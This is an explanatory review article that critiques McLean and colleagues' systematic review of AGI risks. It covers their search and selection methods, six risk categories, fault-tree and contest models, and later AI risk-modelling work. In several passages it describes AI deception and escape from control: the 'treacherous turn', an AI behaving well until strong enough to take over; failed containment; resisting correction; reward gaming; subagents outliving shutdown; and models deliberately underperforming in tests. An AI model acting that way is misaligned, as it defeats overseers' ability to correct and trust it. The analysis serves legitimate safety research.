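# McLean et al.'s 2023 systematic review of the risks of artificial general intelligence

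## What the review asked and how it chose sixteen articles

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can handle a wide range of tasks at least as well as people do, whereas narrow AI does one kind of task, such as recognising faces or steering a car. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades, mostly in books, conference papers and online essays, that people might fail to control a machine more intelligent than themselves. In 2020 six researchers searched for peer-reviewed journal articles on such risks. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) found sixteen articles, sorted the risks in them into six categories, and concluded that the journal literature was small, largely philosophical and vague about the AGI systems it discussed.

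Scott McLean and four of his co-authors (Gemma Read, Jason Thompson, Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon) belonged to the Centre for Human Factors and Sociotechnical Systems at the University of the Sunshine Coast in Queensland, Australia. Chris Baber worked in the computer science school at the University of Birmingham. Human factors is the study of how people, tools and organisations work together, and much of the work is on preventing accidents. Its practitioners tend to analyse people, technology, rules and organisations together as a "sociotechnical system", rather than the machine alone. In the Future of Life Institute's *Paul Matthew Salmon*, Salmon connects his concern with AI safety to Bainbridge's work on the "ironies of automation", a classic argument that automating a job can leave the human operator with its hardest parts. He believes that human factors is key to managing the risks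 of AI, including existential risks.

The review is part of a larger project. In December 2019 the Australian Research Council, which funds university research, awarded Salmon A$460,522 over three years, according to the University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows*. The grant was to forecast the risks of AGI and identify risk controls, which are measures that prevent or limit harm. The university's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* describes three kinds of control the group planned to design and test: controls on the people who build AGI, controls inside the AGI, such as morals and decision rules, and controls in its surroundings, such as regulation and monitoring. The grant record, the Australian Research Council's *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), lists a term of 16 December 2020 to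 15 December 2023, so the group ran its search nearly four months before the funded period began.

The review is usually cited as McLean, Read and colleagues (2023), but its evidence is about three years older. McLean and colleagues searched the databases on 26 August 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They submitted the paper on 20 January 2021, and it appeared online on 13 August 2021. Later writers use the 2023 date because the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* put the paper in a numbered issue only on 4 July 2023. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Risks Associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), part of a collection based on a much larger search, also cites it as 2023.

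### One question, two aims

In a systematic review, researchers state their question, search and selection rules openly enough for others to repeat the work. *The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a review that uses "explicit, systematic methods to collate and synthesise findings" on a clearly formulated question. The method has become especially important in health care. *Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses* (Moher, Liberati and colleagues, 2009) noted that clinicians read such reviews to keep up with their field and that funders may want to see one before they pay for more research.

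McLean and colleagues asked what risks are associated with AGI, and also wanted to gauge how much formal science existed on the subject. These aims conflict. Cataloguing risks calls for the widest possible search, since a danger described in a conference paper is as real as one in a journal, but measuring formal science calls for a strict rule about what counts as science. The group chose a strict rule, and much of the difficulty with the sixteen articles comes from using it to answer the broad question about risks.

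McLean et al. also assumed that someone will build AGI. They acknowledge "much scepticism" among experts, and the assumption lets them avoid arguing the point. On their project page, they go further and give AGI by 2050 as the consensus. Two years before the review's search, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) had gone through the published forecasts in *AGI Safety Literature Review* and found little agreement on whether AGI would arrive, let alone when. They also argued that even a modest chance of AGI would justify studying its risks, just as a city may put up earthquake-safe buildings although an earthquake is fairly unlikely. So the assumption does little harm here, provided the reader remembers that any likelihood in the sixteen articles may still need discounting by the chance that AGI never comes.

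The review defines AGI inconsistently. The introduction describes it as the next generation of AI, "expected to exceed human intelligence in every aspect", which is close to what most writers call artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far above human level. The methods section includes any non-human agent with intelligence at or above the human level. The review used this broader definition to select articles. Six of the sixteen titles contain the word "superintelligence", while only three contain "artificial general intelligence". For readers concerned about a system roughly as capable as a competent office worker, a good part of the evidence is about something much more capable.

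Defining AGI as an agent also leaves out a possibility raised by Eric Drexler, a long-standing writer on advanced technology. Everitt and colleagues report his view that AGI need not be an agent with goals of its own. He describes AI tools doing more and more of the work of developing AI, until the whole process is superhuman but contains no goal-seeking agent.

### From 136 records to sixteen articles

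McLean et al. searched Scopus and Web of Science, which index journals across the sciences, and the database of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The search combined terms for the technology with terms for danger. The technology terms were "artificial general intelligence", "artificial superintelligence", "strong AI" (an older name for AI with a mind like ours), "technological singularity" (the point at which self-improving machines advance beyond what humans can predict) and "technological explosion". The danger terms included safety, risk, threat, accident, security, "unintended behaviour" and value. Several had a wildcard, so that "risk*" also found "risks" and "risky". The group kept only items in English that the databases classed as articles.

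To qualify, an article had to discuss the risks of AI at or above human level and be published in English in a peer-reviewed journal. The team excluded articles that were only about narrow AI, only about when AGI will arrive, or only about the algorithms, engineering, architecture or programming of AGI, as well as commentaries on the different viewpoints about human-level AI. They also excluded conference proceedings, books, reviews, journal editorials, papers on arXiv (a website where researchers post work without waiting for peer review) and grey literature (reports and working papers published outside journals and books).

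| Step | Change | Articles left |
|---|---|---|
| Records from Scopus (61), Web of Science (58) and ACM (17) | | 136 |
| Duplicates | −39 | 97 |
| Rejections on title and abstract | −80 | 17 |
| Rejections after a full reading | −6 | 11 |
| Additions from bibliographies (18 candidates) | +5 | 16 |

The arithmetic is correct, but the text does not list the six articles that were excluded after a full reading or the criterion each failed to meet.

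The last row shows that the databases supplied eleven of the sixteen articles. The group found the other five only by checking the bibliographies of articles it had already accepted. This is good practice and it worked here, but it also shows that the database search had missed nearly a third of the articles. Checking bibliographies can't fill every gap either, because a bibliography contains only earlier work that its author knew about and chose to cite.

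### The missing search terms

The search terms included "technological explosion" but not the standard phrase "intelligence explosion", which refers to a runaway process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. McLean and colleagues use the standard phrase in their introduction, so its absence from the search looks like a slip. They also searched for "superintelligence" only with "artificial" in front of it. Later in the paper, they complain about the inconsistent names for advanced AI and give seven from the articles they reviewed. Four of those seven were not among their own search terms: high-level machine intelligence, superintelligent AI, powerful general artificial intelligence and superintelligent agent.

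The search also omits "existential risk" and "alignment", the usual word for fitting an AI system's goals to human ones. These omissions probably excluded fewer articles than one would expect, since "risk*" picks up "existential risk" and "value*" picks up "value alignment". The technology terms were the main limit on the search. It would have missed an article on the existential risk of "advanced artificial intelligence" that matched the danger terms but used none of the five accepted names for the technology.

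Repeating the search from the printed paper would take some guesswork. The search string joins its terms with OR and AND but has no brackets. In a database that processes AND before OR, it would return every record containing the word "risk". The total was only 136, so the group must have bracketed the terms somehow. The paper also does not state whether the search covered titles, abstracts or full texts.

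### Journals only

McLean and colleagues describe their subject as the peer-reviewed literature, but their selection rule excluded conference papers. In computer science these papers are also peer-reviewed, and for much of the field they are the main way to publish new results. McLean and colleagues acknowledge near the end of the paper that publishing new research this way is standard practice, but they do not estimate how much relevant work they missed.

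The review's rules excluded several works on AGI risk. The survey by Everitt and colleagues, which covers the risks of AGI and the proposals for preventing them, was ineligible both as a conference paper and as a review. It appeared at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main meetings. It builds on research agendas such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and others, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind. Both were ineligible because they circulated on arXiv. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which McLean and colleagues cite repeatedly in their introduction, was ineligible because it is a book. Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk was published in a journal but was excluded as a review.

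The review's six risk categories and their definitions don't name several specific dangers that Everitt and colleagues discuss. A badly designed system might not cooperate while people try to fix it (the problem of corrigibility). A system might also collect the reward its designers set up without doing what they wanted (reward gaming), or make fatal mistakes while it is still learning (the problem of safe exploration). An AGI might create subagents, which are copies or helpers that might keep running after someone shuts the original down. Accepting more formats might not have let all of this work in, because the rule against articles solely about algorithms or engineering could still have excluded some of it. That rule is hard to defend in a review of risks, since so many of the risks arise from how engineers build and train the system.

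Restricting the review to peer-reviewed journal articles was a sensible way to measure how much academic journals had covered the subject by August 2020, but a much less sensible way to find out what the risks are, which was the research question. McLean and colleagues do have a case for the restriction. Bodies such as the World Health Organization base their advice on peer-reviewed research, as do many regulators, so policymakers may not take the danger seriously if hardly any such research on AGI exists. Counting journal articles is a reasonable way to find out whether policymakers have anything to read. McLean and colleagues don't claim that peer review is flawless, and they say that books and other unreviewed work shaped their own thinking.

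### Two doubtful inclusions

With only sixteen articles, each one carries weight, and two of them sit badly with the rules.

McLean and colleagues cite Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt's essay on making AGI friendly to people as a chapter in *Intelligence Unbound*, a book Wiley published in 2014. Books were ineligible for the review, but this is mostly a citation problem, because the essay had already appeared in a journal. Goertzel and Pitt (2012) published it as *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, which describes itself as peer-reviewed. The risk controls that the review attributes to the chapter match the nine techniques in the journal abstract one for one. Citing the journal version would have avoided any objection to the essay's format.

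The inclusion of Torres (2019), *The possibility and risks of artificial general intelligence*, is harder to excuse. It argues that an arms race over AI would almost certainly compromise safety precautions and could wipe out humanity. The article ran in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. According to its *Journal overview*, the magazine "does not undertake a formal peer review process". An editor appraises each manuscript, and promising unsolicited ones go to outside experts. (The page shows the magazine's Doomsday Clock at two minutes to midnight, its setting from January 2018 to January 2020, so it describes the practice at the time of Torres's article.) Torres also calls the piece "a survey", which brings it close to the kind of review that the criteria excluded. McLean et al. do not explain how they checked for peer review. A database filter for "articles" would not have been enough,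 because it sorts documents by type.

Applying the selection rules strictly leaves fifteen articles, or fourteen if Goertzel and Pitt's essay is judged by the version cited. McLean and colleagues class both of the texts that would be excluded as philosophical discussions. Removing them reduces that category from eight of sixteen articles to six of fourteen. The broad picture stays the same, but the published figure of "one half" is less firm than it looks.

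### The PRISMA checklist

McLean and colleagues followed PRISMA, the reporting standard that Moher and colleagues set out in 2009. It consists of a 27-item checklist and a diagram showing how many records remained after each step. McLean's team writes that the guidelines ensure a "comprehensive, replicable and transparent" review. Page and colleagues, who revised the standard, present it more modestly, as guidance on what to report, so a review could follow it fully even if its search was narrow. They warn readers not to use the 2020 version to judge how well someone conducted a review.

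The revised version came out on 29 March 2021, after the group had submitted its paper and four months before the journal accepted it, so it is fair to judge the review by the 2009 checklist. The review does well on many of the checklist's items. It reports the question, the databases, the search date, the eligibility rules and the number of articles at each step, and a table lists the method, risks and controls for each included article.

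The gaps are in the parts that protect readers from the reviewers' own judgement. Under the 2009 checklist, a review should state whether a protocol exists and where people can read it. A public protocol lets outsiders confirm that the reviewers fixed their rules before they saw the results. The review has a "Protocol" heading, but the text beneath it mentions no such document and no registration. The paper also doesn't report how many people screened the articles or whether they worked independently. This is a weaker complaint, because the 2009 checklist was loose on this point and only the 2020 version stresses it. Still, 80 of 97 articles were rejected on title and abstract alone. A second independent reader is the usual safeguard against mistakes at that stage, and might also have caught the Torres article.

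The 2009 checklist also includes an item on how reviewers assessed the risk of bias in each study. McLean and colleagues report no appraisal of quality. This is partly excusable, because the usual tools, which suit medical trials, fit philosophical arguments poorly. But they could have checked simpler things, such as whether a model's numbers came from data or guesswork, or whether an argument relied on a premise that other experts reject. Without such an appraisal, Torres's four-page magazine article and a formal model of the pathways to catastrophe count equally as two of the sixteen articles.

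## The six categories of risk and the articles behind them

McLean and colleagues sorted the risks in the sixteen articles into six categories: AGI removing itself from the control of its human owners or managers; AGI with unsafe goals; the development of unsafe AGI; AGI with poor ethics, morals and values; inadequate management of AGI; and existential risks. They define each briefly and note that an article could fall under more than one, but they don't say which articles belong to each category or how many each contains. Their table of articles has a column headed "Risk categories", but it holds short notes such as "AI confinement/control" instead of the six names. The placements below are therefore reconstructed by matching those notes to the definitions, and a few articles could fit a different category.

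### What each category covers

The control category covers failures to contain or control an AGI during or after its development. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) and Yampolskiy (2012) discuss in general terms how developers might restrict what a highly capable AI can do. Torres's magazine article covers both control and the race to build AGI.

"Unsafe goals" covers human attempts to make an AGI's goals safe, and the possibility that an AGI will make its own goals safe as it improves itself. Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a diagram of how an ASI could cause a catastrophe. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, then put numbers into that diagram. Only these two articles clearly fit the category, so the category, a central subject in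 AGI safety, depends on a single model from one small group of researchers.

The category "Development of unsafe AGI" is about the race to be first, in which haste could produce a poor-quality system. Naudé and Dimitri (2020) model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. A team's chance of winning rises with its own spending, and falls with its rival's spending and the difficulty of the research. If teams care only about winning and refuse to run at an expected loss, the strongest team spends until it expects to break even and the weaker ones stay out. The most research it will buy is *a/c* − *b* units, where *a* is its best possible chance of success, *c* is the cost of a unit of research as a share of the prize, and *b* is the difficulty. With the invented values *a* = 0.5, *c* = 0.1 and *b* = 2, it buys 3 units. A 40 per cent tax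 on the prize cuts that to 1 unit, and a 60 per cent tax ends the race by cutting it to zero.

Naudé and Dimitri therefore recommend a tax that rises with the unfriendliness of the AGI, though they concede that it would ultimately need international coordination. They also recommend a second prize for lesser inventions, which McLean and colleagues list as a risk control. The second prize could backfire, because in the model it makes teams spend more, which raises the chance that somebody builds a dominant AGI. Naudé and Dimitri accept that this makes public control more urgent.

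The ethics category covers an AGI that has no human morals, has the wrong ones or cannot reason about them. Boyles (2018), in *A Case for Machine Ethics in Modeling Human-Level Intelligent Agents*, asks whether human values would survive the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. He compares our position to that of pigs, which could hardly understand why people think it acceptable to slaughter them. Programmers could write moral rules into a machine, let it learn morality from experience as a child does, or combine the two. Boyles finds no firm consensus on which would work. He also argues that an AGI should be capable of moral reasoning because this is a central human ability. But a system could reason expertly about morality without caring about it, as some fraudsters do, so the ability alone offers little protection.

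Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, is more doubtful about machine ethics as a whole. He argues that it might make good behaviour more likely in some situations but cannot guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits on what a machine can compute and the complexity of the world. He also argues that even a complete technical solution would not be enough to ensure good results for society. If he is right, much of the risk could remain even if an AGI had excellent morals.

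"Inadequate management" concerns whether existing risk management and law could cope with AGI. Bradley (2020) examines ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, under which an organisation identifies its risks and assesses the likelihood and consequences of each. Bradley argues that a superintelligent AI could defeat this process by working against the countermeasures or attacking in unanticipated ways, as professional criminals and terrorists do. Bradley instead proposes an approach from the management of criminal threats, which aims to guide and block an adversary's intent. However, according to the AI Standards Hub, the developers of ISO/IEC 23894, a standard for managing AI risks, built it on ISO 31000 and saw no need for new principles. Their standard covers AI in general, so it does not refute an argument about superintelligence, but anyone who applies it to a much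 more capable system will face the weaknesses Bradley describes.

Nindler (2019) assesses the United Nations in a similar way. According to McLean and colleagues, Nindler concludes that the UN needs stronger legal and institutional powers, and proposes a treaty on AI research, international oversight, an enforcement agency and, as a last resort, the use of force. In related work, Narain and colleagues (2019) model the spread of ASI through areas such as manufacturing and communication, and favour a gradual spread.

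The last category, existential risks, covers dangers to humanity as a whole, including "the suffering of the human race". Sotala and Gloor (2017) write about suffering risks, futures with so much suffering that they would be worse than extinction. They propose, among other things, fallback goals, which an AI would pursue if its main goal failed, and designs that stay well away from any that could contribute to mass suffering. Miller (2019) considers unfriendly AGI together with the "great filter", a hypothetical obstacle that stops most civilisations from spreading through space. The review's note on Goertzel and Pitt's essay is just "Risks to humanity", which also places it in this category.

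Two articles match none of the definitions. Chen and Lee (2019) asked university students in Taiwan how they thought advanced AI would affect twelve professions, self-driving vehicles and smart homes. Pueyo (2018) considers the environmental and social effects of a superintelligence that emerges in an economy shaped by neoliberal policies, and suggests "degrowth", a deliberate move away from economic growth.

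| Article | Method | Category (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Philosophical discussion | Control |
| Yampolskiy | Philosophical discussion | Control |
| Torres | Philosophical discussion | Control; race |
| Barrett and Baum | Fault tree and influence diagrams | Control; goals |
| Baum and colleagues | Risk model based on expert views | Control; goals |
| Naudé and Dimitri | Contest model | Race |
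| Boyles | Philosophical discussion | Ethics |
| Brundage | Philosophical discussion | Ethics |
| Bradley | Assessment of a risk standard | Management |
| Nindler | Assessment of UN law and institutions | Management |
| Narain and colleagues | Diffusion, predator–prey and hostility models | Management |
| Goertzel and Pitt | Philosophical discussion | Existential |
| Miller | Bayesian model | Existential |
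| Sotala and Gloor | Philosophical discussion | Existential |
| Chen and Lee | Survey | None |
| Pueyo | Philosophical discussion | None |

The review classifies eight articles as philosophical discussions, five as models, two as assessments of existing standards or law, and one as a survey. The term "model" can suggest more evidence than these articles contain. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, Baum and colleagues offer theirs mainly as illustrations, and Naudé and Dimitri's model of a contest is purely theoretical. The models are valuable because they make their assumptions explicit enough for others to dispute.

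### A fault tree, worked through

A fault tree starts from the accident an analyst wants to prevent and works back through the events and conditions that could produce it. Engineers use such trees to study the safety of nuclear power plants. Barrett and Baum's tree covers one route to catastrophe, in which people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, it becomes an ASI powerful enough to dominate the world, and the ASI uses that power to do enormous harm. One branch covers how the ASI gains power, and the other covers why it acts unsafely. Each branch has three conditions, and catastrophe requires all six. The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

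| Branch | Condition | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|---|
| ASI gains power | Self-improvement can produce an ASI | 0.8 |
| ASI gains power | Someone builds a seed AI | 0.5 |
| ASI gains power | Containment fails | 0.5 |
| ASI acts unsafely | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | 0.44 |
| ASI acts unsafely | It does not make its own goals safe | 0.9 |
| ASI acts unsafely | Nothing deters it | 1.0 |

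An "and" gate joins conditions that must all hold. The analyst can multiply their probabilities if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Here the product is 0.079, or about 8 per cent.

The figure of 0.44 comes from an "or" gate lower in the tree, where any one failure is enough. Barrett and Baum list several ways an attempt to make goals safe could go wrong, including a flaw in the theory and a mistake in applying it. If these two have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and are independent, the chance that neither happens is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves a 0.44 chance of failure. If better engineering eliminated the practical mistakes, the chance of failure would drop to 0.3 and the risk of catastrophe to 5.4 per cent.

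The structure of the tree is also uncertain. Developers could take precautions before the AI starts improving itself and while it is doing so. Barrett and Baum do not know whether either set would be enough or whether safety needs both, so they label the gate "AND/OR?". Suppose the two sets of precautions fail with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4. If either set is enough, the goals become unsafe only when both fail, and the chance of that is 0.2. If safety needs both, the goals become unsafe when either fails, and the chance is 0.7. Replacing 0.44 in the table with these figures gives a total risk of 3.6 per cent if either set is enough and 12.6 per cent if both are needed, and better estimates of the individual probabilities would not settle which is right.

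Barrett and Baum also link five possible interventions to the conditions they might affect. For example, review boards could stop a risky project before anyone builds a seed AI, and safety research could influence the AI's goals. The other three interventions are enhancing human abilities, confining the AI, and "AI enforcement", in which some AIs restrain others. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites the model when discussing how to manage such risks.

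### Bostrom against Goertzel

Baum and colleagues used the same tree to study a dispute between Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two long-standing writers on superintelligence. Bostrom expects that an AI with bad values might behave well until it was strong enough to take over, a shift he calls the "treacherous turn". Goertzel thinks it would give itself away first, because lies are hard to keep up. They also disagree about how difficult it is to give an AI human values, and about whether an AI would keep its original values or drift towards ones that most superintelligent minds share.

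| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Humans fail to make the goals safe | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The AI fails to make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Product, with the other three conditions set to 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

Baum and colleagues derived these numbers from the two men's arguments, and neither man gave them himself. The fivefold gap comes almost entirely from the two conditions about goals, since the difference over containment contributes a factor of only 1.2. Baum and colleagues put the risk at about 25 per cent when they weighted each argument by how convincing they found it, and at 26 per cent when they weighted the arguments equally.

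They gave the treacherous turn a weight of just 0.1, partly because the AI of 2017 could learn to recognise faces but was nowhere near outwitting people. A reader who finds that reasoning dated could raise the weight to 0.9, but the total would rise only to 29 per cent, because in the model this dispute has little effect on containment.

None of these totals is a forecast. Baum and colleagues set the probability of three conditions to 1 for convenience, though they thought it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI, and they warn that 25 per cent may be too high by several orders of magnitude. They also point out that making one condition less likely can make another more likely. Strict confinement reduces the chance of an escape, but it may leave the AI with less human behaviour to learn from, and so make unsafe goals more likely. This trade-off, which doesn't depend on the numbers,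 is probably the article's most useful point.

### The controls

Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey divides responses to AGI risk into three kinds. Societal measures are actions a society takes, such as regulating research. External constraints restrict what an AGI can do, and internal constraints, such as safe motivations, are part of its design. McLean and colleagues adopt this division in their discussion but do not sort the individual controls into the three kinds.

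Most of the controls in the sixteen articles are societal, such as Nindler's treaty, Naudé and Dimitri's tax, Barrett and Baum's review boards, Torres's call for rivals to cooperate, and Pueyo's degrowth. The external controls are confinement and AI enforcement. The internal controls include the moral machines that Boyles discusses, Sotala and Gloor's fallback goals, and the stable, hierarchical goal systems in Goertzel and Pitt's essay. McLean and colleagues think safety may require all three kinds of control, but they found all three in only one article, Barrett and Baum's.

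Some entries in the review's column of controls are not controls. The entry for Miller is the conclusion that humanity should be more optimistic about its long-term survival if unfriendly AGI and the great filter are both real than if only one of them is. The entry for Brundage begins with the claim that there is no hope of building machine ethics on an existing technical core. McLean and colleagues also do not rate how well any of the controls would work, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how much protection is available.

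### Problems with the grouping

The six categories mix causes with outcomes. In Barrett and Baum's tree, failed containment and unsafe goals are conditions that lead to a catastrophe, but the review lists them alongside existential risks, which are outcomes. McLean and colleagues then match their categories to Sotala and Yampolskiy's three kinds of control. The race to build AGI and poor management go with societal measures, containment with external constraints, and goals and ethics with internal constraints. Existential risks match none of the three, because people prevent a catastrophe by acting on its causes.

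Goals and values also overlap heavily. Baum and colleagues use a dispute about whether humans can give an AI desirable values to estimate the chance that humans fail to make its goals safe, so they treat the two as nearly the same question. Goertzel and Pitt's essay could fit any of three categories, because the review's note points to existential risks, several of the essay's techniques concern ethics, and Barrett and Baum cite it as work on safe goals. Counts per category would therefore be unreliable even if the review had printed them.

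A more serious fault is that deliberate misuse has no category, so anyone who used the six categories as a checklist could overlook it. McLean and colleagues mention malevolent groups creating AGI for malicious use in their introduction. Naudé and Dimitri, in one of the sixteen articles, also warn that a terrorist group or a state could win the race and turn AGI against other people. Better safety engineering would not remove this danger, because such a group could do harm with an AGI that did exactly what its owners wanted.

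Chen and Lee's survey exposes a different gap. The six categories fit articles about losing control of a powerful machine much better than articles about living with one. The survey reports what students expect about jobs, cars and homes, which falls short of evidence of harm. None of the categories covers those subjects, or the replacement of the workforce, which the review's introduction mentions as a possibility. Pueyo's article on the economy is also hard to place.

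The review's six broad categories were a reasonable choice for sixteen articles, since a much finer grouping would have left many categories with a single article each. Readers can use them as an index, so an engineer can find the articles on goals and a lawyer those on management. Two of the categories, the race to develop AGI and inadequate management, cover the conduct of people and institutions, which a list of technical faults would leave out. A fault tree is better for working out how likely a catastrophe is, or which safeguard would reduce the risk most, because it shows how one failure depends on another.

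## The gaps the review reported and what has been done about them

McLean and colleagues reported five gaps in the literature. The sixteen articles contained only five models, including Barrett and Baum's fault tree. Few articles covered particular fields of use, little of the work was peer-reviewed, there was no agreed vocabulary, and the AGI systems under discussion were hardly described. The missing descriptions are the biggest obstacle to a proper risk assessment. The six reviewers and two colleagues later tried to fill this gap by describing two imagined AGI systems in detail.

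### Few formal models

McLean and colleagues thought philosophical argument was a necessary starting point because people know little about the actual risks. But the risks of AGI resemble those of other technologies that people work alongside, and safety researchers already have techniques for modelling the risks of those technologies.

Since then researchers have built more risk models, mostly of how people might misuse AI that already exists. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the yearly harm from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They first estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, then ask experts how much a given AI model would change each one.

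As an invented example, suppose 20 criminal groups each attempt an attack five times a year. The attack has three steps, with success rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so on average ten of the 100 attempts succeed. If each success costs $2 million, the yearly loss is $20 million. An AI model that raises the success rate of the second step to 0.8 doubles the loss to $40 million, so the model accounts for the extra $20 million. Because the experts are unsure of the numbers, Murray and colleagues replace each one with a range and repeat the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. This gives a spread of possible losses, which a regulator could use to estimate the chance that the damage will exceed a chosen limit.

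These inputs are easier to check than the ones in Barrett and Baum's tree, since investigators can count attacks and add up losses. In practice, though, Murray and colleagues report a shortage of data on harm that AI has already caused. So few people know both AI and the relevant field that the team has explored using language models as estimators. The estimates could also get worse as AI improves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) points out that a model might deliberately underperform in tests, or have abilities that the tests don't capture.

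*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art. Fault trees work well for nuclear plants and aircraft because engineers can specify the likely failures in advance, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose AI in open-ended conditions. The paper concentrates on AI-assisted cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction, and covers only some forms of loss of control. Modelling has therefore advanced most on deliberate misuse, which has no category in McLean et al.'s review, and much less on an AGI that escapes its owners' control.

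### Few fields of use

Most of the sixteen articles discussed risks to humanity in general. McLean and colleagues were surprised that none dealt with defence or healthcare. They cited Seth Baum's 2017 survey of 45 active AGI projects, nine of which had military connections, and suggested that the military research was either secret or not about risk. A simpler explanation is that their search missed relevant articles, since an article on "autonomous weapons" would not have matched any of their technology terms.

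In healthcare, they worried about AGI systems with the power to make life-or-death decisions, such as one that is told to eradicate cancer and kills everyone with a genetic predisposition to it.

Defence writers have since discussed AGI, though not always to assess its risks. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for a military readership, predicts AGI within a decade and calls for the "Free World" to win the race to build it while avoiding the existential dangers that the winner would still face. An annex on human factors from the European Defence Agency is closer to what McLean and colleagues had asked for. It examines the case of a drone operator with an AI assistant and lists the people affected, including commanding officers and civilians around the target. But the AI in this case supports a human operator's decisions and is far less capable than an AGI would be.

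In July 2026, BAE Systems unveiled the UK's first autonomous uncrewed combat aircraft, designed for electronic warfare and precision strikes. *BAE Systems Unveils Brontanax* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, describes the aircraft as a credible future risk and reports no harm so far.

*Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* uses interviews with developers, clinicians, managers and regulators to trace the risks of healthcare tools that read scans or recommend a referral. A related review of AI's dangers to workers, *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards*, identifies 14 categories of hazard but finds that the literature on controlling them is sparse and rests mostly on opinion and experience. If the evidence is this weak for AI already in workplaces, the lack of tested controls for AGI is not surprising.

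### Little peer-reviewed work

McLean and colleagues found the same shortage in Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2015 survey. Fewer than a third of its 314 references were peer-reviewed journal articles, and many of those were not directly about AI. McLean and colleagues feared that this shortage might lead policymakers to underestimate the danger.

That prediction has mostly proved wrong, as governments have acted without a large journal literature. Jackson and colleagues list several measures that call on developers to assess systemic risks, including the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the commitments that 16 AI developers signed at the Seoul AI Safety Summit. At the same summit, 27 nations and the EU signed a ministerial statement. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) reports that the federation and the Future of Life Institute held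 a forum at the US Capitol in September 2025 on the security implications of advanced AI, including AGI. The papers by Murray and colleagues and by Jackson and colleagues directly address regulators' needs, but they appeared on arXiv, so the review's rules would have excluded them.

McLean and colleagues had a stronger case for wanting more rigorous research. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, and Jackson and colleagues found no agreement on what it would be. Regulators can therefore demand an assessment before anyone has a tested way of doing one. More peer review would only partly help, because referees can find faulty arguments and arithmetic errors, but nobody can validate a risk model without data on actual outcomes.

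### No agreed terms

The sixteen articles used seven names for advanced AI, and McLean and colleagues mention others that Ben Goertzel had collected, such as "computational intelligence" and "cognitive architecture". They recommended standardising the vocabulary through a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and revise their answers after seeing the group's. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has since used the Delphi method with 272 experts, but its purpose was to find out which risks matter most.

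Some of the variety in terms is useful. A cognitive architecture is a design for a mind, while superintelligence is a level of ability, so a single label for both would cause more confusion than it removed. The review's use of "AGI" for everything from human level upwards has the same drawback. Two years after the review appeared, the group softened its claim that AGI would be superhuman in every aspect. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) described systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks much as people do, and would arguably surpass them.

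Recent risk modellers largely avoid the problem of defining AGI by writing about "general-purpose", "frontier" or "advanced" AI and then specifying a scenario. An estimate of cyber damage, for example, depends on how well a model performs each step of the attack, not on whether it counts as AGI. The vocabulary of risk is also unsettled. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that "risk modelling" has no universally accepted definition. In finance it usually means mathematics with probability distributions, but in AI it can mean a step-by-step account of how harm might happen, without any numbers.

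### No description of the AGI

Thirteen of the sixteen articles do not describe what their AGI does. McLean and colleagues credit the other three with a description, but these are also thin. Chen and Lee name professions and settings, Narain and colleagues name sectors of the economy, and Bradley says only that the system is malicious, not what work it does.

A safety engineer can do little without some account of the tasks a system performs and the goals it pursues. McLean and colleagues explain that most formal methods of risk assessment need at least this much, and that the most advanced also need a description of the wider system, including the people, equipment and rules.

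The assessment of ordinary drones shows why. *A prospective method to support Unmanned Aircraft Systems operators* describes an approach in which the probabilities of some threats, such as bad weather or a technical fault, depend on the time and place of the flight and the equipment. Others, such as the physical and mental state of the crew, can keep a fixed value. The analyst then looks for any likely threat with only one safeguard, or any threat with none. Someone asked to assess "a drone", with no route or equipment given, could not fill in the first group of probabilities and so could not find the weak points, and "an AGI" is a far vaguer subject.

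Barrett and Baum did not need such a description, but only because their tree covers a single outcome. A hospital could not use it to decide which alarm needs a backup.

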